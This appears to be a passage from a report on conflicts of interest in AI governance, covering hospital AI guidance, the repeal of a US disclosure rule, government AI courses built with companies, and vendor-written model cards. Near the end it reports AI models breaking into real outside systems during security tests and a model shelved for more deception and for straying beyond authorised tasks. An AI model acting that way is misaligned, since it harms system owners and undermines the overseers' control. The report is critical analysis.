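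The document is much vaguer about standards. It doesn't specify how accurate a tool should be or how many cases make an adequate test, and it asks hospitals to address bias "when possible". It describes itself as an initial, high-level document and promises detailed playbooks, followed by a voluntary certification. It covers how to adopt AI responsibly but has little on whether a hospital needs a particular tool.

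A critique in *JAMA* focused on small hospitals, which may lack the staff to do what the guidance asks. Only 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

Even with enough money and staff, a small hospital may have too few patients to test a model reliably. If it admits 2,000 patients a year and 3% of them develop sepsis, it has 60 cases. If its model catches 36 of them, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%. Testing for bias is harder because the groups are smaller. If 10 of the 60 patients belong to a minority group and the model catches 6 of them, the interval for that group runs from roughly 30% to 90%. After a year of careful testing, the hospital still could not tell a fair model from a badly biased one. It would need to pool its results with similar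 hospitals. The coalition has thousands of members and could organise this.

Critics also say the large companies could use the coalition to entrench themselves. The guidance recommends the coalition's own model card as "a great way" to collect information from developers, and mentions the coalition's forthcoming registry of health AI as a model for voluntary reporting. If certification makes hospitals expect such documents, a large developer can assign a team to produce them, while a start-up with a better product may struggle. The guidance also argues that voluntary reporting reduces the potential for "stifling regulatory burden". Avoiding regulation is in the interest of the coalition's corporate members, though hospitals dislike paperwork too.

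The conflict of interest is a risk, but no harm has been demonstrated. The guidance names no product, and a company with a weak product would rather not answer its questions. Developers also have to help design model cards because they hold the information. Still, the guidance is worth monitoring because the sepsis bundles also began as voluntary advice.

### The federal disclosure rule

For almost two years, hospitals did not have to rely on voluntary answers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, which ONC calls source attributes.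 Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who built the tool and who funded it, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would drop these requirements. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One of the revisions would end the AI "model card" requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as reasons.

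ONC published the final rule in October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it abolishes the 31 attributes and the risk management requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

ONC justified removing the AI disclosure requirements by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7%. Removing the AI disclosures accounts for only part of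 that total.

The developers' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though its statement doesn't mention the AI disclosures. A large majority of the public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that choose software and monitor its safety, rather than doctors at the bedside. ONC's evidence is about clinicians, so it doesn't address that argument.

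ONC's appeal to other regulators is also weaker than it looks. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the prediction tools built into record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the anti-discrimination rule. A tool could satisfy that rule by treating every group of patients equally and still miss two-thirds of sepsis cases.

Still, the lost disclosures had limits, because the developer filled in the label and could have reported a figure like Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 in good faith. The entry on how the developer validated the tool would have been more useful, because a careful reader could have found the billing codes there. A label of this kind helps a hospital decide what to test but can't replace the test.

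A Medicare pilot scheme in six states shows what checking can reveal. Companies in the scheme use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and they earn a share of the savings from refusals. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, raising the total to 84%. These figures are public only because the agency kept records and the foundation sued to get them.

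Hospitals can still ask for all 31 facts when they buy software and write the answers into a contract that requires the developer to update them with each new version. A large hospital system has the lawyers and bargaining power to insist on this, but a rural hospital with one software supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier publishes.

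## Government AI courses that involve AI companies

People who enrol in a government course see a department's name and may assume that nobody behind the course gains from what they learn, whereas a hospital reading a software supplier's documents knows that a seller wrote them. American doctors were in a similar position when their state medical boards gave them a book on opioids that opioid makers had helped pay for.

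Companies play different roles in government AI courses. The US Labor Department wrote its own lessons and let a company deliver them for free. In Britain, technology companies write the courses and a government agency checks them. Estonia, Greece and Italian universities have agreements with OpenAI that cover a chatbot and training in how to use it.

### Seven days of text messages

On 24 March 2026 the US Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free introduction to AI. Anyone in the United States can text "READY" to a short number and receive a ten-minute lesson each day for a week, without needing a laptop or an internet connection. The department called the course a "public-private partnership" with Arist, which sells text-message training to large employers. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told the US public radio network NPR that the department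 had developed the content and that Arist delivered it free, without a contracting process, under a White House scheme in which companies pledge to support AI education (Michigan Public, *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more*, 2026).

Arist announced that Amazon supplied it with cloud computing and that Meta was its advertising partner. Neither company has a product among the 13 tools listed in the fifth lesson, which include chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But both sell services that depend on AI, and they gain if more people use it. One of the 13, the chart-making tool Datawrapper, contains no AI, according to its maker, so it seems nobody checked the list closely.

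People who teach AI and media literacy mostly liked the course. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington Bothell called it "a nice little course" that was good on giving the AI context, making specific requests and checking the results, though "a little too rosy" in places. In *Make America AI-Ready*, a review on a Princeton University blog that reproduces all seven lessons, Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues praised the emphasis on human responsibility. In one quiz question, a colleague submits an AI-written report with an invented statistic, and the correct answer is that the colleague is to blame.

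The reviewers' most serious criticism was about privacy. The seventh lesson tells learners never to give an AI tool their medical records or confidential work data, and its quiz adds full income details to the list. But the fourth lesson suggests pasting in a résumé and sharing monthly expenses, and the fifth recommends AI for questions about medical symptoms. The contradiction may be carelessness, but the early exercises all tend towards giving the tools more data. One lesson also links to a video that suggests asking a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. Stockton declined to answer NPR's questions about that.

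Castleman and colleagues also found very little about work in the course, which is odd given that it comes from the department that exists to protect workers. Employers use AI to choose whom to hire, monitor performance and decide on layoffs, but the lessons cover it almost entirely as a tool that workers choose to use themselves. Lauren McFerran, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, told NPR it was "misleading at best" to suggest that the big danger is a failure to check facts. She wanted workers to ask whether they were training a product that would take their jobs.

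Seventy minutes of text messages can't cover everything, and Stockton described the course as a starting point. If the department chose the topics, Arist isn't to blame for the omission. The department had its own reason to stress the benefits of AI, because the administration wants Americans to adopt it and presents the course as part of that policy. Arist did gain something from the final lesson, which sent learners to an AI summit it was sponsoring, with the motivational speakers Tony Robbins and Dean Graziosi. The summit appeared to be free, but the reviewers wondered what else the speakers might be selling.

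### More use as a result

At the end of the course, learners report how often they now use AI by choosing daily, a few times a week, occasionally, or "Not yet, but I'm more open to it now". No option fits people who have tried AI and decided against it. Learners who choose "occasionally" see a challenge to find one routine task for AI that week, and those who choose "a few times a week" see "Great!" An earlier quiz question describes a friend who tried AI once and got useless junk. The answer marked correct is that the friend's prompt was probably too vague. Vague prompts are often the cause, but AI also does some tasks badly however well the user words the request.

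Arist's chief executive, Michael Ioffe, reported the course's early results at a conference in late March, where he shared the stage with Stockton. He said the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage".

A company that sells AI has good reason to measure use, because customers who use a product more are more likely to pay for it. But learners need to know whether their work got better or took less time. Suppose a clerk uses AI for five tasks a week and saves 10 minutes on each. After a course she uses it for 15 tasks, but on each of the ten new ones, checking and correcting the output takes 4 minutes more than the AI saves. Her use has tripled, but her weekly saving has fallen from 50 minutes to 10.

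Usage counts are somewhat informative for educators, since nobody benefits from a tool they never open. But they can't separate good uses from bad ones, and a learner who sensibly stops using AI for one task is counted as a failure. Because the course ran by text message, the department could have followed up a month later at very little cost, asking whether learners had caught an error or given up on AI for some task. The follow-up would also have tested the course's opening promise, which invites learners to imagine what they would do with five extra hours a week. According to NPR, early research suggests that most people do not get that free time, and some software developers say AI has made their work more intense.

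### Britain's free courses

In January 2026 the British government expanded AI Skills Boost, a programme that offers every adult free online courses, some taking less than 20 minutes. The government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 and make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 (UK government, *Free AI training for all*). Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft are among the companies that developed the courses (Smith, 2026, *AI Skills Boost*). Phil Smith chairs Skills England, the government agency that checks the courses.

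The agency's standard is Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), a short list of six skills:

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI for routine tasks
- using simple software that automates work
- adjusting a tool's settings
- understanding the risks and consequences of AI
- analysing information with AI, which includes checking its output for errors

Smith wrote that the agency had developed the standard "with industry experts", whom he did not name. Companies then used the standard to create their courses. Industry therefore helped to write both the standard and the courses based on it, though Skills England makes the final decision. The standard covers when people should rely on their own judgement, but it also presents as a benefit that people who learn the technical skills are "more likely to use AI in work", the same measure that Arist chose.

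Skills England checks a course's content against the list of six skills. The American course had no equivalent check from outside the department. But the check doesn't establish what learners can do afterwards. Anyone who finishes an approved course receives a digital badge meant to assure employers that the holder can use simple AI tools safely and responsibly. A 20-minute course can mention all six skills but leaves little time to practise any of them.

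The government reported that people had completed one million courses between June 2025 and January 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, it refused to break the figure down by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity. The total includes the partner companies' own employees. The consultancy PwC UK, which designed the programme's AI Skills Hub website, counted just over 2,000 registered users in the site's first seven months, so nearly all the completions must have happened elsewhere. Outsiders have reason to want the details because, in a similar scheme during the pandemic, officials counted some web visits as registrations and some three-minute viewings as completed courses.

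Skills England had checked only 14 of the hub's 595 courses, according to *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, a Computer Weekly article by ten academics and campaigners. One listed course misdescribed British law on intellectual property, and its creators said nobody had consulted them before linking to it. Patel found that about 60% of the listed courses charge a fee, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon charge for only four of their 137. Sue Pember of HOLEX, an adult education network, worried that the hub could become a marketing tool for expensive courses.

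Several of the same critics argue in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) that even the approved courses are too narrow, leaving out people's rights, how to negotiate over AI at work, and whether to use it at all. They want the government to support independent programmes run with local organisations. Some of these critics lead organisations that could receive such support, so they too have a secondary interest. Their complaint about content can still be checked easily against the six skills, none of which covers workers' rights.

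### Estonia's agreement with OpenAI

Some governments get the training from the company that supplies the product. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* describes a package that combines ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for schools and universities, with research, teacher training and certificates. Estonia, Greece, Italy's university rectors, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates were the first to join. Because the country has already chosen the tool by the time training starts, the trainer has little reason to compare it with a rival or with using no tool. It still makes sense to train teachers on the tool they will use.

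Estonia has kept more control than most buyers could. Its programme, AI Leap, began in 2025 and covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in the first year, according to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants. The education ministry and private partners split the €4 million cost of the pilot year equally. The student app runs on ChatGPT, but OpenAI built it with researchers at the University of Tartu, and it behaves differently from the ordinary chatbot. For example, a student who asks for an essay on Greek gods first has to answer questions about what the essay is for.

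Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, such as prompting students to find their own mistakes, and developers adjust the app where it doesn't meet them. The Estonian side also insisted that OpenAI not train its models on students' conversations, and that the app recognise signs of distress and direct students to local support services. Teachers received premium accounts for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini months before students got the app, so they could compare the two, which a package from one company would not have allowed.

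Evaluation is the weaker part of Estonia's programme. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and students' chat logs. Random assignment and standardised tests are strong protections, and few national programmes plan a trial. But OpenAI and Tartu both helped build the app, so two of the three evaluators are testing their own work. Estonia also gave the app to every school at once, which makes it harder to find students without access for comparison.

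The case study gave only usage figures, with the trial's findings due later in 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them used the app each week, which is less than a fifth of eligible students. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that ChatGPT Edu has reached over 20,000 students in Estonia. That may be a later count, but it is also the number of students who were offered the app from the start. Eurydice, the EU's information network on education, reported in November that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year. The decision to expand probably came before the trial's results.

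### Leaving the agreement

Estonia could use its 19 criteria to test another company's model if it wanted to replace ChatGPT. Italy's universities have detailed written exit terms. CRUI (2025), the conference of Italian university rectors, signed a 36-month contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, access to its models for building apps, and training and support. When the contract ends, or whenever a university asks, OpenAI must delete or return the personal data it has processed, except what the law requires it to keep. Universities can audit OpenAI's data protection, and each decides whether to join.

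Moving data is easier than the other work of leaving. A university that has built teaching apps on OpenAI's models would have to adapt them, and staff trained on ChatGPT would have to learn another tool. The price also comes up for review every year, and the universities may have grown dependent on the product by the time it does.

A licence costs €11.11 if the universities order the minimum of 20,000, and €7.05 if they order between 20,001 and 40,000. If the lower price applies to every licence, 20,000 licences cost €222,200 and 20,001 cost about €141,000. The discount gives universities a reason to sign up staff who may not need the tool, and the training then gives those staff a reason to use it. Volume discounts are common, though, and CRUI expected to start at the lower price anyway.

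Outsiders can examine much less of Greece's course. The Greek government signed a memorandum with OpenAI in September 2025 and began training teachers in 20 schools that autumn. OpenAI said it would co-design the training, while the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charity, would run the project. Migliorisi's *Greece, ChatGPT enters schools* reported that participation was voluntary for teachers, that the ministry had started a data protection assessment and that the contracts forbade the sale or sharing of school data.

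The digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2026) asked the ministry for the documents and received no answer. In March 2026 it was one of 22 organisations and experts that signed an open letter to the minister. Four members of parliament then submitted a formal question, *Εισαγωγή εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στη δημόσια εκπαίδευση* (Hellenic Parliament, 2026), requesting the memorandum's full text and asking whether the ministry had considered open-source models. According to Fotopoulou's *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?*, the memorandum is not legally binding. Greece could therefore leave easily, but OpenAI could withdraw just as easily after schools had planned their teaching around its product.

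### When the training is a gift

Italy's rectors bought ChatGPT Edu through a negotiated procedure under the country's procurement law, so outsiders can read the contract. Donated services often avoid that process. US federal procurement rules, which normally require competition, apply when agencies use public funds to acquire goods or services by contract. Arist charged the Labor Department nothing, so the department had no purchase to put out to tender.

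European law has a similar limit. EU procurement rules and Britain's Procurement Act 2023 both apply to contracts "for pecuniary interest", meaning that the supplier receives something of value in return. In a 2020 Slovenian case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a contract falls outside this definition if the public body owes nothing in return. The court found the supplier's hope of gaining a reference or entering a new market too uncertain to count. A company might expect the same rewards from a free national course.

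Other rules on gifts deal with different problems. The US Antideficiency Act bars federal agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies or where another law permits it. Government auditors have long allowed free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to ask for payment. The Act is meant to stop agencies from running up bills that Congress has not approved, so it does not cover bias in free lessons.

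US ethics rules also bar federal employees from using their office to endorse a product or company, with a few exceptions. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told NPR that even listing products in a government course uses "public resources to promote private interests". He said the administration was not enforcing the laws against this, and called Arist's free work "exceedingly suspicious". NPR reported no evidence that Arist had asked for anything improper, and the company did not reply to NPR's request for an interview.

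Stockton said that the department was not endorsing any private company and had listed a diverse range of tools that people could choose whether to consider. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it favoured some chatbots over others, but a rule against endorsing a product is poorly suited to a course that promotes AI use in general.

Officials who accept free training may never have to compare it with an alternative, publish the terms or say how they will judge the result. This lack of scrutiny matters even though the training is free, because it takes learners' time. If a million people took the Labor Department's course, they would spend more than 1.1 million hours on it. The department did make one useful promise in writing, that nobody would share or sell learners' phone numbers for marketing.

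Buying training does not guarantee that it is good. Several providers bid to build Britain's AI Skills Hub, according to Computer Weekly, and the winner's site still listed a course that got British law wrong. Competitive bidding also takes time, and a department that waited for it might have offered no course in 2026.

Some training comes as part of a purchase, so officials may examine the product's price more closely than the accompanying advice. Under an agreement that runs from October 2026 to December 2028, OpenAI offers US government agencies its products, estimates of how much agencies will use them, buyer guidance, webinars and a training academy for public servants. OpenAI therefore earns money from use while advising its customers on how much use to expect. It also supplies spending controls that let an agency cap the bill if the estimate is too high.

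## Model cards written by the companies that sell the models

A school or hospital can check the claims in a developer's free course or prompt guide against the chatbot's model card, but the developer wrote that too. The card usually contains more bad news than the training material, but it is long, and most of it concerns dangers that a head teacher or hospital manager can do little about.

### From two pages to 28,000 words

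Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish one or two pages with every model, covering its intended uses, training and test data, results and limits.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" emphasizes that averages can hide high error rates for particular groups. One of its sample cards describes a program that judges whether people in photographs are smiling. The card lists light-hearted uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and rules out detecting emotions. It also gives error rates by age and sex. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A buyer could quickly see what the program was for and which groups it misjudged most often.

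That format suits a model with one use, such as Epic's sepsis score. For general chatbots, developers now publish much longer "system cards", which also cover the filters and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 28,000 words long, according to *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that compares 28 recent cards from nine developers.

Developers use system cards mainly to explain why they think a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health on pages 17 to 19, then hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) for about a page. The next 50 pages cover whether the model keeps to its restrictions and whether people can monitor its reasoning. Some of this matters to an ordinary buyer. For example, one test examines what the model does when its search tool is broken, and a teacher who uses a chatbot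 to look things up would want to know whether it reports the failure.

### What a buyer would find

Before choosing a chatbot, a school or hospital would want error rates on tasks like its own, a list of unsuitable uses, results for different groups of people, and a log of changes. The table shows what a reader learns about each of these from the contents list of OpenAI's Astra card and the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), since few managers will have time to read much further. Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has stricter filters.

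| What a buyer needs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on its own tasks | Partly: tests on health conversations and on errors that users had flagged | General claims of progress in coding and knowledge work |
| Unsuitable uses | Tests of how the model handles forbidden requests | Some biology and cybersecurity tasks that Fable blocks |
| Results by group | Separate safety tests for users under 18 | Tests of bias, within a set that gave mixed results |
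| Log of changes | The card for GPT-6.2, in November, has one | Comparisons with the previous model |

Hospitals can learn more from model cards than schools can. OpenAI's HealthBench test gives some idea of how well a model answers medical questions, but not of how well it would summarise a particular hospital's records. None of the headings in the Astra card's first nine chapters mentions teaching or marking.

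The hallucination test uses cases that users had flagged, which helps OpenAI check whether a new model repeats an old one's mistakes. The results don't show how often the model makes errors in ordinary work, because users flag only the errors they notice. A nurse may report an absurd drug dose, but a wrong dose that looks plausible will probably never reach the test.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. In an August 2026 update to its card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Testing at the highest setting is the cautious choice for dangerous capabilities. But a manager who used such a score to judge how much the model would help with everyday work would expect too much, since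 most staff would use lower settings.

Teachers can't use tests of forbidden requests to find out which permitted tasks a model does badly, because these tests only show what the developer doesn't want it to do. Anthropic's summary is more useful on one point. In it, the company warns that Fable's cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless requests, and will do so more often than those of another Claude model, Opus 5. A hospital's computer security team would want to know that before buying.

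In the same August update, OpenAI introduced tests for users under 18 that measure the model against safety standards for teenagers. These are welcome for schools, but they do not show whether a chatbot explains fractions as well to pupils still learning English as to fluent speakers.

Neither card stayed current for long. Anthropic released the next version of its model on 9 November, and OpenAI followed on 17 November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A hospital committee that began studying the September cards in autumn would have had new ones to read before Christmas. The change log in the GPT-6.2 card may help, though such a log can record corrections to the document without explaining how the model's behaviour has changed.

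### Compared with a drug label

As with model cards, the company that sells a prescription drug in the United States writes the first draft of its printed label, but what happens before and after the drafting is different.

A drug company must register most of its trials in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and state the main outcome it will measure. AI developers have no such duty, so readers can't tell how many tests a developer ran and left out. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and its developer compares the two on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance of at least one such gain is

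1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The developer could then truthfully report a significant improvement without mentioning the other 19 tests. Selective reporting of this kind has happened in public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The site's rules allowed this.

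When a drug company applies for approval, FDA staff reanalyse the trial data and negotiate the wording of the label. Each approved use needs substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials. The company's advertising must be consistent with the label, so Parke-Davis broke the law when it promoted gabapentin for unapproved conditions. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to add a warning.

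| Step | US drug label | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| The seller drafts the text | Yes | Yes |
| The seller registers tests in advance | Yes, for most trials | No |
| A regulator checks the data and approves each claim | Yes | No |
| Advertising must match the document | Yes | No, though general law bans deceptive advertising |
| The seller must report harm after release | Yes | Only the gravest incidents, under some state laws |
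| A regulator can order a warning | Yes | No general power in the US |

AI developers can advertise their models without outside approval, and no rule requires their claims to be based on the evidence in their model cards. For example, Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), states that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and that testers found them clearer than earlier versions.

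A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee that a label is right. The FDA approved the statement that OxyContin's slow release was believed to reduce its potential for abuse, and approved Xigris based on one trial. Approval is also slow. The FDA's target for a standard review of a new drug is ten months, and Free Systems lists seven OpenAI models released between November 2025 and September 2026. After a review that long, a chatbot would be several versions old when it reached a school. Registering tests in advance wouldn't cause this delay, since a developer could do it on the day it planned them.

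### Late cards and the Transparency Index

A company can release an AI model without a model card, whereas a drug can't go on sale before its label is ready. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, in a launch it treated as experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its card in August. In all three cases, early adopters, who have the least outside evidence to go on, had no card either.

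Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, from the sources of training data to a log of changes to the model, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the most thorough measure of what developers publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle group.

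Some of the fall in scores comes from changes in method, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the 100 criteria in 2025 and added companies they had not graded before, including xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much energy it used to train its model, but did not in 2025.

The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for documents before they sign, which would be encouraging for hospitals. But companies that wrote their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher than the rest, so a good score partly reflects the effort put into reporting. Companies also get credit for publishing a result even if the result is poor, so a company could score 95 with a model that is useless for marking essays.

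The index's researchers disclosed a conflict of interest of their own. One of them, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already completed the scores, and another author independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Google's score fell by six points that year, so there is no sign of favouritism.

### Tests that a developer paid for

Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many test results but often too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions during training may have memorized the answers. If a model has seen 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, and gets 95% of those and 60% of the rest right, its published score is 67%, which is (190 + 480)/1,000. The 60% would be a better guide to how it would do on questions from a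 new hospital or classroom.

A dispute over the mathematics test FrontierMath shows how funding can add to this concern. The research group Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, with hundreds of new problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on this material, and admitted that it should have been more open.

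Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of a newer set of problems. Both figures could be accurate, because the problem sets differed and OpenAI had tuned the public model for speed and everyday use. But customers could buy only the public version. FrontierMath is still in use, and Free Systems includes its hardest tier among the headline results for GPT-6 Astra.

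Commercial ties are common in the research behind these tests. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers and in more than a third of those from 2024. They counted every such tie as a conflict of interest, a broader definition than Rodwin's, and did not examine whether the results were biased. They recommend a compulsory statement of interests, which the field's main association did not require. Experience in medicine suggests that such a statement would help researchers trace the ties more than it would help readers correct for them.

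### Bad news that developers publish

Developers do report unfavourable findings. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 card that results on its standard safety tests were mixed compared with the previous model's. Citing recent incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". A model's behaviour is misaligned when it pursues something its developer or user did not intend.

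Anthropic had disclosed four of these incidents between July and September. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In September, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. Disclosing the break-ins is only moderate evidence of candour, since the systems' owners could have revealed them. Anthropic's judgement that its models were at fault is stronger evidence.

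OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, at a commercial cost. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Those faults would matter in any office, where an assistant might, for example, send a letter it was only asked to draft.

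This candour sometimes extends to everyday reliability. In an October 2025 update to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that a new version of the model did slightly worse than the old one on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of hallucinated answers rose from 49% to 52%. The update was mainly about how the model handles sensitive conversations, so OpenAI could have left the table out.

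A developer's incentive to publish a worrying result depends on what the result shows. A frightening result about hacking can make a model seem powerful. In its card, Anthropic describes the same models as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any it has released, which is a selling point for security firms as well as a warning to regulators. A result showing that a model misreads one discharge letter in 30 would not help sell it, and hospitals could use that result to compare the model with its competitors.

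Outsiders also read model cards closely for severe risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) two days after the launch, and OpenAI's in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) four days after OpenAI published it. Much of both reviews is about biological weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. Government testers and specialist groups examine models for such dangers, and the Astra card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the firm Apollo Research. A developer who played down one of these risks would have a fair chance of being caught, but hardly anyone checks a card's implications for marking homework.

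Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. A developer can test whether a model helps with weapons and report an answer that holds for every customer. Reliability varies from one hospital to another, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. But a developer could still publish its own error rates for the tasks its prompt guides recommend.

### Disclosure laws and hired auditors

Several laws now require some disclosures that used to be voluntary, at least from the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

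SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their own frameworks. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer that exaggerated how well its chatbot plans lessons would not break this law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires safety frameworks, and it cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These laws are also about severe harm. Meanwhile, the federal rule that made suppliers of hospital record software describe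 their prediction tools is about to lapse.

The European Union comes closer to what a buyer needs. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what a model can and can't do, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 provides a standard form. The documents go to companies that build products on the model, and to regulators on request, so a school that buys a chatbot may never see them. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't, mostly because they published more on topics such as usage policies.

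OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Center for AI Safety newsletter). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and reports that the government is continuing to rely on self-regulation.

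The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, set up an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

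An outside auditor with access to a developer's records could find things that a reader of a system card could not. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who will want the contract renewed. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created a public body to inspect their work. No equivalent body inspects the work of AI auditors yet. None of the five dated commitments concerns whether a product works in a classroom or hospital ward as its seller claims.

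Claims about usefulness fall under ordinary consumer law, which authorities usually enforce after customers have bought the product. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records at four or more large hospitals in the state. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general's investigators thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed either to explain how it calculates such figures whenever it advertises them or to have an independent auditor check them.

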